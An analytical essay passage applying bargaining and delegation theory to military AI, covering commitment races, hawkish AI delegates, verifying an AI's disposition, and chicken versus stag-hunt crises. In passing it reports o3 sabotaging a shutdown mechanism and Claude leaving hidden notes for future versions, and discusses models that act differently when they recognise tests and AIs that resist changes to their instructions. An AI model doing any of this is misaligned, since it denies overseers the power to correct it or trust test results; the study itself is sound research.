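Two sides can bind themselves to incompatible demands even if both want to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AIs with abilities as broad as a person's) that each resolve to punish bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses a different standard of fairness, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

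Sharing a river shows how such standards can conflict (the figures are not Kokotajlo's). The river supplies 100 units of water, and neither state gets any without an agreement. State 1 could use all 100 units, but state 2 could use only 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two states' gains, which gives each state 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each state the same fraction of the most it could use, here two thirds, so state 1 gets about 67 and state 2 about 33. If state 1's machine will fight rather than accept less than 67, and state 2's machine will fight rather than accept less than 50, peace would require 117 units, more than the river supplies.

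An agent that thinks longer before committing might discover the problem, but its rival may commit first. Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh learning more against moving early, and so to commit sooner than is best for them collectively. For states, this would mean fielding a machine before anyone had properly tested what it would demand or how it would respond to a rival's machine.

One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so they may be rare among machines too. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a programmer can bind an AI by changing its code. He adds that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people and may care less about their reputations. These two reasons apply less well to machines that belong to states, because a rival can retaliate against the state, and governments deal with each other for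 decades and so have reputations to protect. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation usually discourages both making threats and giving in to them, except when the stakes are very high, as they would be in a nuclear crisis.

He called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and was not certain the problem was big. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), proposed a solution, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

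### Militarized bargaining

A study group at Harvard's Belfer Center examined how AI might affect real crises. According to *AI and Geopolitics*, the center's summary of the group's work in 2025, the group explored how AI might change communication between warring states, what new paths escalation might take, and how states could lock in bargains under the threat of war. It also asked whether states would use general language models or specialized systems for these purposes, and whether specialized systems would learn from historical records or from simulations.

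*Code, Command, and Conflict*, the group's white paper (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), concludes that autonomous weapons can make threats more credible without a large mobilization, because they project force precisely and cheaply. This mechanism differs from tying a leader's hands. In the chicken table, A would lose 10 in a collision. If sending drones instead of soldiers cut that loss to 0.5, A's own leader would prefer to stand firm and would not need a hawkish delegate. But a rival can infer less about resolve from the use of cheap weapons, since a government that cares little about a dispute can afford to deploy them.

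Suppose a state stations armed drones along a strait and orders them to sink any warship that crosses a line. The threat is easy to maintain, and no officer has to decide whether to fire. But the drones might sink a ship that drifted over the line in a storm, or one that a faulty sensor wrongly placed there. Mishra and colleagues warn that such weapons can cut the time between detecting a target and firing from minutes to seconds, leaving people less time to deliberate and diplomats less chance to calm a crisis. An AI working from incomplete or misleading data might also recommend a premature or excessive response.

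Horowitz, who spoke to the group, suggested an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on Cold War agreements about encounters at sea and in the air. It would set rules for autonomous systems in peacetime and standard steps for calming dangerous incidents. The group's organizer, Anatoly Levshin, was more sceptical that AI would change strategy much. In the abstract for his Belfer Center seminar, *The Oracle of Delphi Entranced*, he said he would argue that the expected transformation was "largely unwarranted".

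### The people who build the machine and can stop it

Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that people still control the machine, since they design it, switch it on and may be able to switch it off. A sceptic could therefore say that automation has only moved the human choice somewhere else.

A leader commits himself by making the choice early, as a driver in a game of chicken does by throwing away his steering wheel. He decides to build and activate the machine before the rival has crossed the line, when he is accepting a risk of war but not yet starting one. He may find that much easier than ordering an attack. If he leaves the machine off until a crisis begins, though, the rival may doubt that he will ever activate it.

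A leader's ability to override the machine is a stronger objection, because he can use it after a rival has defied the threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that a commitment made through an AI may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. If a rival doubts a state's threats, the state therefore has a reason to hand more of the decision to the AI.

By the rough figures in the chicken table, B should yield if it thinks A is more than 10% likely to stand firm. Suppose A's leader, given an hour, would cancel the machine's threat 95% of the time. B then puts the chance of a collision at 5% and stands firm. If the machine acts so fast that the leader could cancel only 80% of the time, the chance rises to 20% and B yields. A would gain nothing by weakening the override further, so long as B knew these odds, and the chance that a false alarm ends in a collision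 would already have risen from 5% to 20%. The pressure to remove people altogether is strongest when the rival does not know the odds and suspects that the leader could still step in.

People who can override a machine may not do so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts how, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to stop the system, but they trusted it. A rival who expects operators to defer like this may take an automated threat seriously even if humans can override it, but the same deference makes accidents more likely.

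How much a machine strengthens a state's commitment depends mainly on whether leaders have the time and communications to stop it. In a blockade or border standoff that lasts for weeks, a leader has many chances to switch the machine off, so his own resolve still matters most and the machine adds little. It adds more when it must respond to a missile or cyberattack within seconds, or when an attack has already killed everyone with the authority to stop it.

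## The case that a hidden or replaceable delegate commits no one

An owner who claims to have an aggressive manager may have given the manager ordinary instructions, or may change aggressive instructions after a rival has acted. The rival has reason to suspect both. Rivals have reason to suspect the same of a government that uses military AI, and the government may find it harder to convince them otherwise, because outsiders can observe less about a program than about a general.

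### Secret contracts

In the earlier example of two firms, firm 2 cut back to 3 units because it knew about the bonus that firm 1's manager received. If the contract is secret, claiming to pay the bonus works no better than announcing a high output, because if firm 2 believed the claim, firm 1's owner would do better to pay no bonus and make 4.5 units. If firm 2 expects 4.5 units, it will make 3.75, firm 1's best reply to that is 4.125, and the adjustments continue. Each firm's output is the best reply to the other's only when both make 4 units, as they would have without the manager.

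Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, generalized this result. He argued that secret contracts lead to the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as no delegation. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. For Katz's result to hold, everyone must know that a contract exists that solves the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort.

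Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. Contract terms that an owner adopts for some other purpose may then commit the agent as a side effect. For example, an owner who cannot tell how hard his manager works might base the manager's pay on sales to keep him working. A rival could guess this without reading the contract and would expect the manager to sell aggressively.

A rival can guess that a warship's missile defences fire quickly, because the ship would need them to even if nobody else knew about them. The rival can't use the same reasoning to guess that a government has made its AI eager to fight, because that eagerness is useful only for its effect on the rival. A government that could keep the AI's aims secret would therefore have no reason to make the AI eager to fight.

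### Seeing the delegate but not the contract

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argued that delegation can work as a commitment even if the rival knows only that it faces a delegate and not what the delegate's instructions are. In their example, player 1 has $6 to divide and must offer player 2 either $1 or $5. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Without a delegate, player 2 would accept $1 rather than get nothing, so player 1 offers $1.

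Player 2 can instead hire an agent to reply for him. A "tough" contract rewards the agent for refusing $1 or accepting $5, while a "weak" contract rewards him for accepting either. Player 1 sees that player 2 has hired an agent, but not which contract the agent has. An agent with a weak contract would accept $1, which player 2 could have done himself without paying anyone. Player 1 can therefore infer that the contract is tough, and offers $5. If hiring the agent costs $1, player 2 keeps $4.

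In another equilibrium, player 2 hires nobody because he expects player 1 to assume that any agent he hires is weak. Koçkesen and Ok consider that assumption unreasonable, since people seldom go to the trouble and expense of hiring someone by mistake.

Their argument works because player 2 has no other reason to hire an agent. States have many other reasons to buy military AI. It may react faster than people, cost less or keep soldiers out of danger, so a rival learns little about the AI's aims from the purchase. The inference would be stronger if a state handed over a decision that its officers had plenty of time to make and usually made better than the AI.

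### Evidence that is sometimes wrong

A rival may have evidence that is usually right, which falls between secrecy and full disclosure. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error could destroy the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with the payoffs below. The leader's payoff comes first, and the action names are added here.

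| | Follower gives way | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader presses | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more by holding back. The follower's best response is to give way if the leader presses and to resist if the leader holds back. The leader presses and gets 5 if the follower can see its choice, but holds back and gets 4 if the follower can't.

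Now suppose the follower sees the leader's choice correctly 99% of the time. If she were certain that the leader was pressing, she would dismiss any sign to the contrary as an error and give way. The leader could then hold back and get 6. Pressing with certainty is therefore not an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without any randomizing) is the one where the leader gets 4.

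Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomizing. If players can randomize, his game has an equilibrium close to full commitment when the noise is small. If the evidence is 99% accurate, the leader presses 99% of the time. A sign that he is holding back is then as likely to be false as true, so the follower sometimes gives way and sometimes resists. Under Turocy's payoffs, the leader earns about 4.99 on average. Turocy shows that this equilibrium exists if the evidence is at least 75% accurate, and at exactly 75% the leader still earns 4.5.

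It is less certain which equilibrium real players would reach. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) examined many ways players might learn or adapt, and found that almost all of them allowed the outcome in which the leader has no advantage. But *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a similar game in the laboratory, with signals of varying quality, and experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. The experiment is a reason to doubt that small errors alone would make a hawkish delegate useless.

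A rival might also choose not to observe the delegate. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action has even a small cost, payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe it. A follower who already knows what she will find has no reason to bear that cost, and if she doesn't check, the leader has no reason to keep his commitment. The result weakens if players are not perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also found an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy.

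Some players may refuse to inspect a rival's delegate even if doing so takes no effort. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), suggests that an AI might cut off its information about another AI's commitments to show that they cannot influence it. This is risky, because the other AI might do the same. A government could likewise turn down an invitation to inspect a rival's hawkish AI.

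### Rare but conclusive evidence

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied populations in which people act on their preferences, but their actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. They varied how often people see each other's preferences, from never to always. If preferences are never visible, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the actual payoffs, so unusual preferences gain no lasting advantage by influencing opponents. A stable outcome must be efficient if people always see each other's preferences.

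According to *A note on "Evolution of Preferences" (2017)*, Dekel and colleagues found that some equilibria that are stable when people never observe an opponent's preferences may become unstable if people sometimes see them exactly, no matter how rarely. The note adds that these equilibria stay stable if people instead receive an almost uninformative signal of those preferences, no matter how often.

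The duopoly gives a similar reason to value occasional but exact evidence. Suppose firm 2 sees firm 1's contract with probability *s*, firm 1's manager knows whether firm 2 has seen it, and firm 2's own manager has no bonus. If firm 2 does not see the contract, it expects the bonus that would be best for firm 1's owner, which is 24*s*/(9 − *s*).

| Chance that firm 2 sees the contract | Best bonus | Outputs of firms 1 and 2 | Firm 1's profit |
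|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4, 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 4.18, 3.91 | 16.34 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 4.94, 3.53 | 17.44 |
| 100% | 3 | 6, 3 | 18 |

A 50% chance that the rival sees a contract preserves almost three quarters of the gain from a public one. A state might therefore benefit from a hawkish AI that its rival had only some chance of examining, provided the examination was conclusive. But the AI would be less hawkish than one the rival was sure to see.

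### Changing the instructions later

Even a contract that everyone has read commits the player who delegates only while it stays in force. In Koçkesen and Ok's example, suppose player 1 sees the tough contract but offers $1 anyway. If the agent refuses, player 2 gets nothing. Player 2 and the agent would therefore do better to cancel the contract, accept the dollar and share the gain. Player 1 foresees this and offers $1, so the contract has no effect. Koçkesen and Ok avoid the problem by assuming that the parties cannot renegotiate once the game has begun.

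*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) explains why this happens more generally. Once the rival has defied the threat, the principal and agent can both gain by changing their contract. If they can renegotiate freely, the outcome is therefore the same as it would have been without a delegate, at least if the contract can cover everything that both sides might do.

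Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) considered a public contract that the parties may later rewrite in secret. As Gerratana and Koçkesen describe the model, the agent then learns something that affects the payoffs and can quit. If he stays, he and the other side choose their actions simultaneously. The other side has read a contract that may no longer apply, and can infer only that the agent would not have accepted new terms he liked less than the old ones. Caillaud and colleagues found that the public contract can still have some value as a commitment, depending on whether the two sides' actions are strategic substitutes or complements and on whether each side's actions help or harm the other.

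Renegotiation can also fail because the principal doesn't know what the rival has done. Gerratana and Koçkesen give a bargaining example in which an agent receives a poor offer and asks his principal for easier terms so that he can accept it. The principal cannot see the offer and suspects that the agent has received a good one and wants to keep more of the proceeds, so he refuses and the tough contract survives. In a similar second game, the agent can propose a fixed payment that benefits the principal whatever the rival has done. The principal agrees, and the commitment fails.

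A government would usually find it easier to change an AI's instructions than to renegotiate with a human agent. The agent in these models has to consent, but a government that controls a program can edit or replace it without offering anything in return. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that the operators of AI systems often shape their output with system prompts, standing instructions that outsiders generally can't see. Changing a few lines of text might also attract less public notice than dismissing a belligerent general. Unless it were out of contact, as a submarine might be, the machine could also send its owner a record of what its sensors had detected, which would remove the ignorance that protects a contract in Gerratana and Koçkesen's example.

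An AI that resisted changes would commit its owner more firmly. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. But a government that deployed such an AI would lose the power to correct the AI's mistakes.

### What a state could show

A state that wanted to convince a rival that its AI was hawkish could disclose the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that largely determine what the model does. The rival could then run the model through thousands of invented crises. The results would be strong evidence of how the model behaved in those crises, but the rival would still have to believe that the state had deployed the same weights with the same system prompt.

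Even someone who has a model's weights can't directly read its aims from them. *An Economy of AI Agents* says that the workings of neural networks are still largely mysterious and that even the builders can't be sure what goals a system is pursuing. DiGiovanni mentions interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, as a possible way to make commitments verifiable. But he lists them among capabilities that AIs might develop, and his model assumes fully credible commitments from the start.

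Disclosure would also be dangerous. The rival might learn from the weights which false radar images would make the AI hold its fire or attack the wrong target. It could also copy the model for its own forces. Showing the weights only to a trusted inspector would reduce these risks, but the rival would then have to trust the inspector.

Test results reveal less, but the state can choose which ones to publish. A rival would want to set some of the test questions itself and know how many unfavorable results the state left out. The state could also publish a model specification, which describes how the developers want a model to behave. DiGiovanni suggests that AIs could put norms for bargaining in a specification that others can audit. A specification is evidence of what the developers intended, but not of whether training achieved it.

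Military exercises are easier for outsiders to watch. They can show that a system finds targets and coordinates an attack, but they reveal little about how it would weigh the loss of a city, because no city is at risk. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, considers a related difficulty in security games, where a defender assigns guards and an attacker looks for gaps. These models usually assume that the attacker can learn the guards' habits by watching them repeatedly. Conitzer asks what happens if the attacker can observe only some aspects of the defense. Similarly, a rival watching an exercise may be able to count the drones but not see how their software reaches decisions.

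Past conduct in real crises would be better evidence, because real losses would have been at stake. But serious crises are rare, and the state may have updated the software since the last one. An old version's record is useful only if the new version has similar dispositions. According to *An Economy of AI Agents*, recent research has challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences, so even the same version might behave differently in two crises.

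### Machines that recognize a test

Tests are less informative if a model can recognize them and behave differently. Developers usually worry that a dangerous model will act harmlessly during a test. A government that wanted to bluff would instead want a cautious model that acts aggressively whenever it detects an inspection.

In the chicken table, B should yield if it thinks A is more than 10% likely to stand firm. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 5% chance that A's machine is hawkish, in which case it will always stand firm. Otherwise the machine is cautious and will yield in a real crisis, but it stands firm in any test it recognizes. B tests the machine once, and it stands firm.

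If a cautious machine would recognize the test 30% of the time, B should now put the chance that the machine is hawkish at about 15%, and should yield. If it would recognize the test 60% of the time, the chance is only about 8%, and B should stand firm. B should switch from yielding to standing firm when the recognition rate reaches about 47%. Repeating the test wouldn't help if the machine recognized the same clue every time.

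*An Economy of AI Agents* describes a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude, expecting developers to wipe its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for later versions of itself. The episode shows that a model's expectations about its future can affect what it does in a test, which gives inspectors a reason to ask what a model believes about its situation as well as what it does. It doesn't show that Claude pretended to have different aims because it was being tested.

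### Whether the machine is switched on

A rival that fully understood an AI would still need to know whether the AI was in charge. Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* examines autonomous weapons and deterrence. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, he focused on two features of these weapons, their greater speed and the reduced human control over battlefield choices. Control is hard to observe from outside. A drone that chooses its own targets may look just like one that waits for a pilot's approval, and its owner may be able to switch it between the two modes in flight.

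Inspectors who found the autonomous mode on would not know whether it stayed on after they left. In Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*, Horowitz said that limits on the use of autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques". He was referring to proving that a state was not using autonomy, but a state trying to prove that it was would face much the same problem. Counting weapons, as inspectors do for missiles, would not reveal who or what was deciding when to fire them.

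Because of this uncertainty, a state can bluff by claiming that a hawkish AI controls its forces while its officers still make the decision. A rival that knows such a bluff is possible may ignore the claim even when it is true, which makes it harder for a state to commit itself by delegating.

### How to find out whether a rival can know

Researchers could test whether outsiders can learn an AI's disposition. One team would train pairs of equally capable models, one hawkish and the other cautious but trained to look hawkish under inspection. A second team would try to tell them apart, first using published test results, then by questioning the models, and finally by examining their weights. The second team's success rate at each stage would show how much a state had to disclose to be believed. The first team should also be free to swap the models after the inspection, because a rival that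 identified the inspected model correctly but missed a later swap still wouldn't know what it would face in a crisis.

How accurately a rival must judge the delegate depends on the dispute. In the game of chicken, the rival only has to judge whether the delegate is likely enough to stand firm. Where concessions can vary in size, as in Jackson and Morelli's model, the rival must also judge how hawkish the delegate is, or it may offer too little.

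Success in the laboratory would not show whether governments act on such evidence. The strongest proof would be records from a real crisis showing that officials offered more, or called off an attack, because of what they had learned about the other side's software.

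## The case that aggressive delegates leave both sides worse off

A hawkish delegate can do harm even when the rival knows how hawkish it is and nobody can replace it. The stakes may turn out higher than its principal expected. The rival may respond aggressively, or may refuse to give way because it expects an attack whatever it does. If both states appoint such delegates, the delegates may make incompatible demands.

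### A sensible gamble that sometimes ends in war

In Jackson and Morelli's fifth example, a country that chose its leader first could appoint one with a bias of 3, collect 10 and avoid war. Their sixth example differs only in that the country picks its leader before knowing what share of the loser's wealth the winner of a war would take. The share is 40% with probability α and 60% otherwise, and both countries learn it before they bargain. Each country still has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, and would still lose 10% of its wealth in the fighting.

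If the share is 60%, each country expects to gain 30 and lose 40 from a war. A leader with bias *B* then wants 30 − 40/*B* to keep the peace, instead of the 20 − 30/*B* he would want at 40%. Country 2's unbiased leader will pay at most 10 in either case, because war would cost his citizens 10 on average. Each cell gives country 1's wealth, then country 2's.

| Bias of country 1's leader | Winner takes 40% | Winner takes 60% |
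|---|---|---|
| 2 | 105, 95 (transfer of 5) | 110, 90 (transfer of 10) |
| 3 | 110, 90 (transfer of 10) | 90, 90 (war) |

The leader with a bias of 3 would demand about 16.7 when the winner takes 60%, so the countries go to war. Choosing a compromise leader with a bias of 2.5 doesn't help, because that leader would also demand too much at 60% and would collect only 8 at 40%.

Country 1 therefore expects 90 + 20α from the harsher leader and 110 − 5α from the milder one, so the harsher leader is better when α is above 0.8. At α = 0.9, the harsher leader yields 108 on average and the milder one 105.5. A government that cares only about its citizens' average wealth therefore accepts a 10% chance of a war that neither population wants.

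Country 1 is still right to choose a biased leader, since it would have only 100 with an unbiased one. The gamble hurts Country 2, which expects 90 instead of the 94.5 it would have had against the milder leader. War is the only outcome that leaves both countries worse off than they would have been without any hawk. Since countries want biased leaders only when rivals can buy peace, Jackson and Morelli conclude that transfers and enforceable treaties may indirectly cause war.

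The war happens because country 1 fixes the leader's bias before it knows the stakes. A delegate with a bias of 3 at 40% and 2 at 60% would collect 10 every time. Programmers could try to build an AI that adjusts its bias this way, but they would have to foresee everything that might change the stakes, and anything they missed could still lead to war.

### Chicken and the stag hunt

These examples assume that the rival gives way to a hawk. It does in the game of chicken, where the players' choices are strategic substitutes, but in the stag hunt their choices are strategic complements. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to leave should leave too, so fear alone can make the hunt fail.

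In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2012) put both games into one model. Each state chooses to be hawkish or dovish, and they note that being hawkish can mean choosing a hawkish agent, as when Israelis vote for Likud rather than Kadima. Being hawkish lowers a state's payoff by *c*. A hawkish state gains μ if the other is dovish, and a dovish state loses *d* if the other is hawkish. The choices are complements if *d* is larger than μ and substitutes if *d* is smaller. The table shows one state's payoffs for illustrative numbers, with *c* equal to 4.

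| | Stag hunt (μ = 2, *d* = 6): rival hawkish | Stag hunt: rival dovish | Chicken (μ = 6, *d* = 2): rival hawkish | Chicken: rival dovish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be hawkish | −4 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Be dovish | −6 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If one state appoints a delegate that subtracts 1 instead of 4 from its payoff for being hawkish, the delegate will be hawkish in both games, whatever the rival does. In chicken, the rival would rather lose 2 than 4, so it backs down and the principal gains 2. In the stag hunt, the rival would rather lose 4 than 6, so it becomes hawkish too. Both states then lose 4, although both could have had 0 by staying dovish.

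Fear can spread when neither state knows the other's costs. In the stag hunt above, suppose each leader's cost could be anything from 0 to 8 with equal likelihood. Only a quarter of leaders, those with costs below 2, would be hawkish whatever the other side did. But leaders with slightly higher costs will be hawkish in case they face one of that quarter, which gives others reason to fear them too. Half of all leaders end up hawkish, by Baliga and Sjöström's formula.

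### A hawkish voice beside the leader

Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist in country A who knows how reluctant A's leader is to fight. The extremist cannot make the decision and can only send a public message. A hawkish extremist wants A's leader to be aggressive but prefers B to stay dovish.

In the stag hunt, the extremist can cause a conflict by provoking B. He does so only when A's leader is wavering and would stay dovish unless B seemed dangerous. B infers from the provocation that A will be hawkish, so it becomes hawkish too, and A's leader follows out of fear. The extremist's silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A's leader is probably not one of these waverers, who would have kept the peace if left alone. With costs spread from 0 to 8, the extremist's presence raises the chance that both sides are hawkish from 25% to about 36% and cuts the chance that both are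 dovish from 25% to about 17%. These figures are calculated from the model's formulas. Even the most hawkish leaders would be better off without him, since they too want the other side to be dovish.

In a game of chicken, a hawkish extremist has no influence. He would always send whichever message made B back down, so B would learn nothing from it. Kellogg Insight's article on the research, *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), quotes Baliga saying that "hawkish extremist behavior makes everybody worse off all the time", but the model supports this only when actions are strategic complements.

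Baliga and Sjöström's main example is the conflict between India and Pakistan. In December 2001, militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian Parliament. India mobilized, and Pakistan's president moved troops to the Indian border from the Afghan border, where they had been deployed after the September 11 attacks. Other rivalries, such as the one between Israelis and Palestinians, are harder to classify because the same conflict may resemble a stag hunt for one side and chicken for the other. Baliga and Sjöström cite research finding that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence either had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

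A hawkish AI that drafted a government's warnings and public statements would be in a similar position to the extremist, even if it controlled no weapons. It might have information about how willing the government was to fight, and its messages could frighten the rival into acting first. The theory would apply only if the rival knew that the AI was both hawkish and well informed.

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested the theory in a laboratory game with strategic complements. A third player saw one player's cost of being hawkish and then recommended a hawkish or dovish choice to both. In some groups this third player gained from peace, and in others from provoking one player. The theory predicted that only the provocateur would affect the outcome. But hawkish messages made hawkish choices more likely and dovish messages made them less likely,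 largely regardless of which kind of third player sent them. The messages also carried no information about the player's cost. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that a message drew both players' attention to the same course of action. The experiment supports the claim that hawkish talk can spread conflict, but not Baliga and Sjöström's explanation of how it does so. It did not test whether hawkish talk is harmless in the game of chicken.

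### Which game fast military AI resembles

Whether states are playing chicken or a stag hunt depends partly on their weapons. In Baliga and Sjöström (2019), *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, two states divide a territory, and either may challenge the division by sending forces to occupy more. If both challenge, they fight with their ordinary odds of winning. If only one does, the other can concede or fight, but the challenger may be more likely to win because it moved first. The choices are strategic complements, as in a stag hunt, if fighting would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise they are strategic substitutes, as in chicken.

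Suppose each state holds half the territory and values its own half at 75 but the other's at only 25. A challenger demands as much as the other state will concede, so a state that waits ends up as badly off as if it had fought second, unless losing its whole half would be less bad, in which case it loses that half. The next table applies the model to these values, leaving out the diplomatic and political harm a state suffers by making a challenge.

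| Cost of fighting | First mover's chance of winning | Gain from challenging if the rival also challenges | Gain from challenging if it does not | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0 | 11.7 | Substitutes |
| 10 | 80% | 30 | 21.7 | Complements |
| 30 | 80% | 20 | 25 | Substitutes |

In the second row, a state loses 65 if it waits while its rival challenges, but only 35 if it challenges too. It therefore has the most reason to be aggressive when it expects its rival to be aggressive.

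Military AI could move states towards this row. Faster targeting and coordinated attacks might give the first mover a larger advantage, and drones that replace soldiers might reduce the losses from fighting. Between nuclear powers, war may remain so destructive that the game is still chicken. But Baliga and Sjöström point out that this conclusion depends on the assumption that a state can always avoid war by conceding. If states fear surprise attacks that lead automatically to war, their actions could be strategic complements even when war would be very destructive. A system that strikes within seconds leaves the victim no time to concede, so a nuclear crisis involving such systems could resemble a stag hunt.

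AI might instead help defenders more, for example by shooting down incoming missiles, and governments could misjudge which side it helps. New siege cannon gave attackers the advantage in the late fifteenth century, until star-shaped forts removed it. By the First World War, trenches favoured defenders, but many people in Germany and Britain still believed that attackers had the advantage. Baliga and Sjöström cite that war as an example of how policies can backfire when governments misread the situation.

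Even in a stag hunt, a hawkish delegate can help. Baliga and Sjöström consider a state that delegates to an agent slightly less afraid of fighting. The agent may seem more threatening, but it may also concede less when challenged, which gives the rival less to gain from a challenge. They find that such a delegate makes the rival more aggressive only if the rival's choices are strategic complements and the principal would otherwise have conceded everything. In the second row of the table, the principal would have kept a small part of the territory, so the delegate would help. If moving first raised the chance of winning to 95%, the principal would otherwise have conceded everything, and the delegate would only frighten the rival.

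How designers make an AI hawkish also matters. Baliga and Sjöström show that when fighting does little damage, an agent that values territory more than its principal does may concede more, because it has more to lose if a war goes badly.

A delegate that wins territory may make the rival more dangerous. In a two-round version of the model, a state that loses ground in the first round has more reason to challenge in the second. In Baliga and Sjöström's numerical example, each state challenges 20% of the time in a one-round game, but neither challenges in the first round of a two-round game. An AI trained only to do well in the present crisis would miss this reason for restraint.

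### A threat the rival cannot avoid

A hawk's weaker assurance can cancel out the benefit of its stronger threat. Suppose country 1 demands 8 from country 2 in the setting of Jackson and Morelli's fifth example. If country 2 refuses, it has 100 without a war and 90 on average after one. If it pays, it has 92 in peace, but only 86 on average if country 1 attacks anyway. (The last figure assumes that the payment does not change the odds of winning.)

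| Who decides for country 1 | Chance of attack after refusal | Chance of attack after payment | Country 2 expects from refusing | Country 2 expects from paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant leader | 70% | 0 | 93 | 92 |
| Hawk who keeps bargains | 95% | 0 | 90.5 | 92 |
| Hawk who may attack anyway | 95% | 30% | 90.5 | 90.2 |

Only the hawk who keeps bargains gets paid. The other hawk's threat is just as believable, but country 2 does slightly better by refusing.

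Pauly (2024) calls this problem the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*. When a state makes its threats more credible, it can make its promise of restraint less credible. His book *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) cites estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time. He argues that targets often fear punishment even if they comply, because the state threatening them may have other demands, other states may also want to punish them, and a concession may reveal something that invites new threats.

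One of Pauly's remedies is for the threatening state to show that it controls potential "spoilers", who might inflict the punishment against its wishes. A government that hands its forces to a hawkish AI it cannot restrain cannot show this, because the AI could itself become a spoiler.

Pauly tests the argument on efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes. In the 1990s, Iraqi leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or without them. Libya's leader Muammar Qaddafi responded to the 2003 United States invasion of Iraq by seeking assurances that he would not be attacked after disarming. According to Pauly, Iran entered the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement only once the threat of an Israeli attack had become less credible.

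Pauly draws on captured recordings, government archives and interviews, which are good evidence of what the leaders feared. But all his cases concern compellence, and assurance may be easier to convey in deterrence. He also acknowledges a partial exception in Iran, which scaled back its weapons programme in 2003 under severe threats although nobody had tried to assure it. A sufficiently frightening delegate might therefore win some concessions even if the rival doubted its restraint.

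Kydd and McManus (2017) argue in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* that threats are useful in many disputes, because there are usually several settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat can get the state making it a better one. A state needs to offer assurances only when there would otherwise be a war, either because the sides place too little value on compromise or because power is shifting between them. By this reasoning, a hawkish delegate may do little harm in a tariff dispute, where a concession doesn't change the military balance. It would do more harm in a dispute like the one over the Sudetenland in 1938, when Czechoslovakia gave up its border fortifications along with the land.

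Much of the disagreement depends on whether a state has any reason to attack after getting what it wants. Pauly notes that theories of bargaining often assume it does not, because fighting is costly. That assumption is least safe for a hawkish delegate, which gives those costs less weight. A long record of keeping bargains could reassure the rival, and *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* identifies a reputation for restraint as one of the two things that determine whether a rival believes an assurance. But a newly deployed AI would have no such reputation.

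### Incompatible commitments

In the late 1950s, China and India sent troops into remote border areas that each claimed. Baliga and Sjöström write that neither government wanted a war, but neither could back down once its forces were in place, and the two countries went to war in 1962. Two hawkish delegates could create the same problem by committing their governments to demands that cannot both be met.

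Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, showed how two rational bargainers can fail to agree. They announce their demands simultaneously, and each then learns how much it would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible and both sides would lose too much by backing down, there is no agreement. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, notes that, surprisingly, some risk of disagreement is unavoidable in Crawford's model when large losses from backing down are unlikely. A possible explanation is that when commitments seldom hold, each side can risk an ambitious demand, and occasionally neither can back down.

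In a 2008 paper that Baliga and Sjöström summarize, Ellingsen and Miettinen considered commitments that are easy to attempt but sometimes fail. They found that both sides attempt the largest commitment possible, even when both attempts will probably succeed and prevent an agreement.

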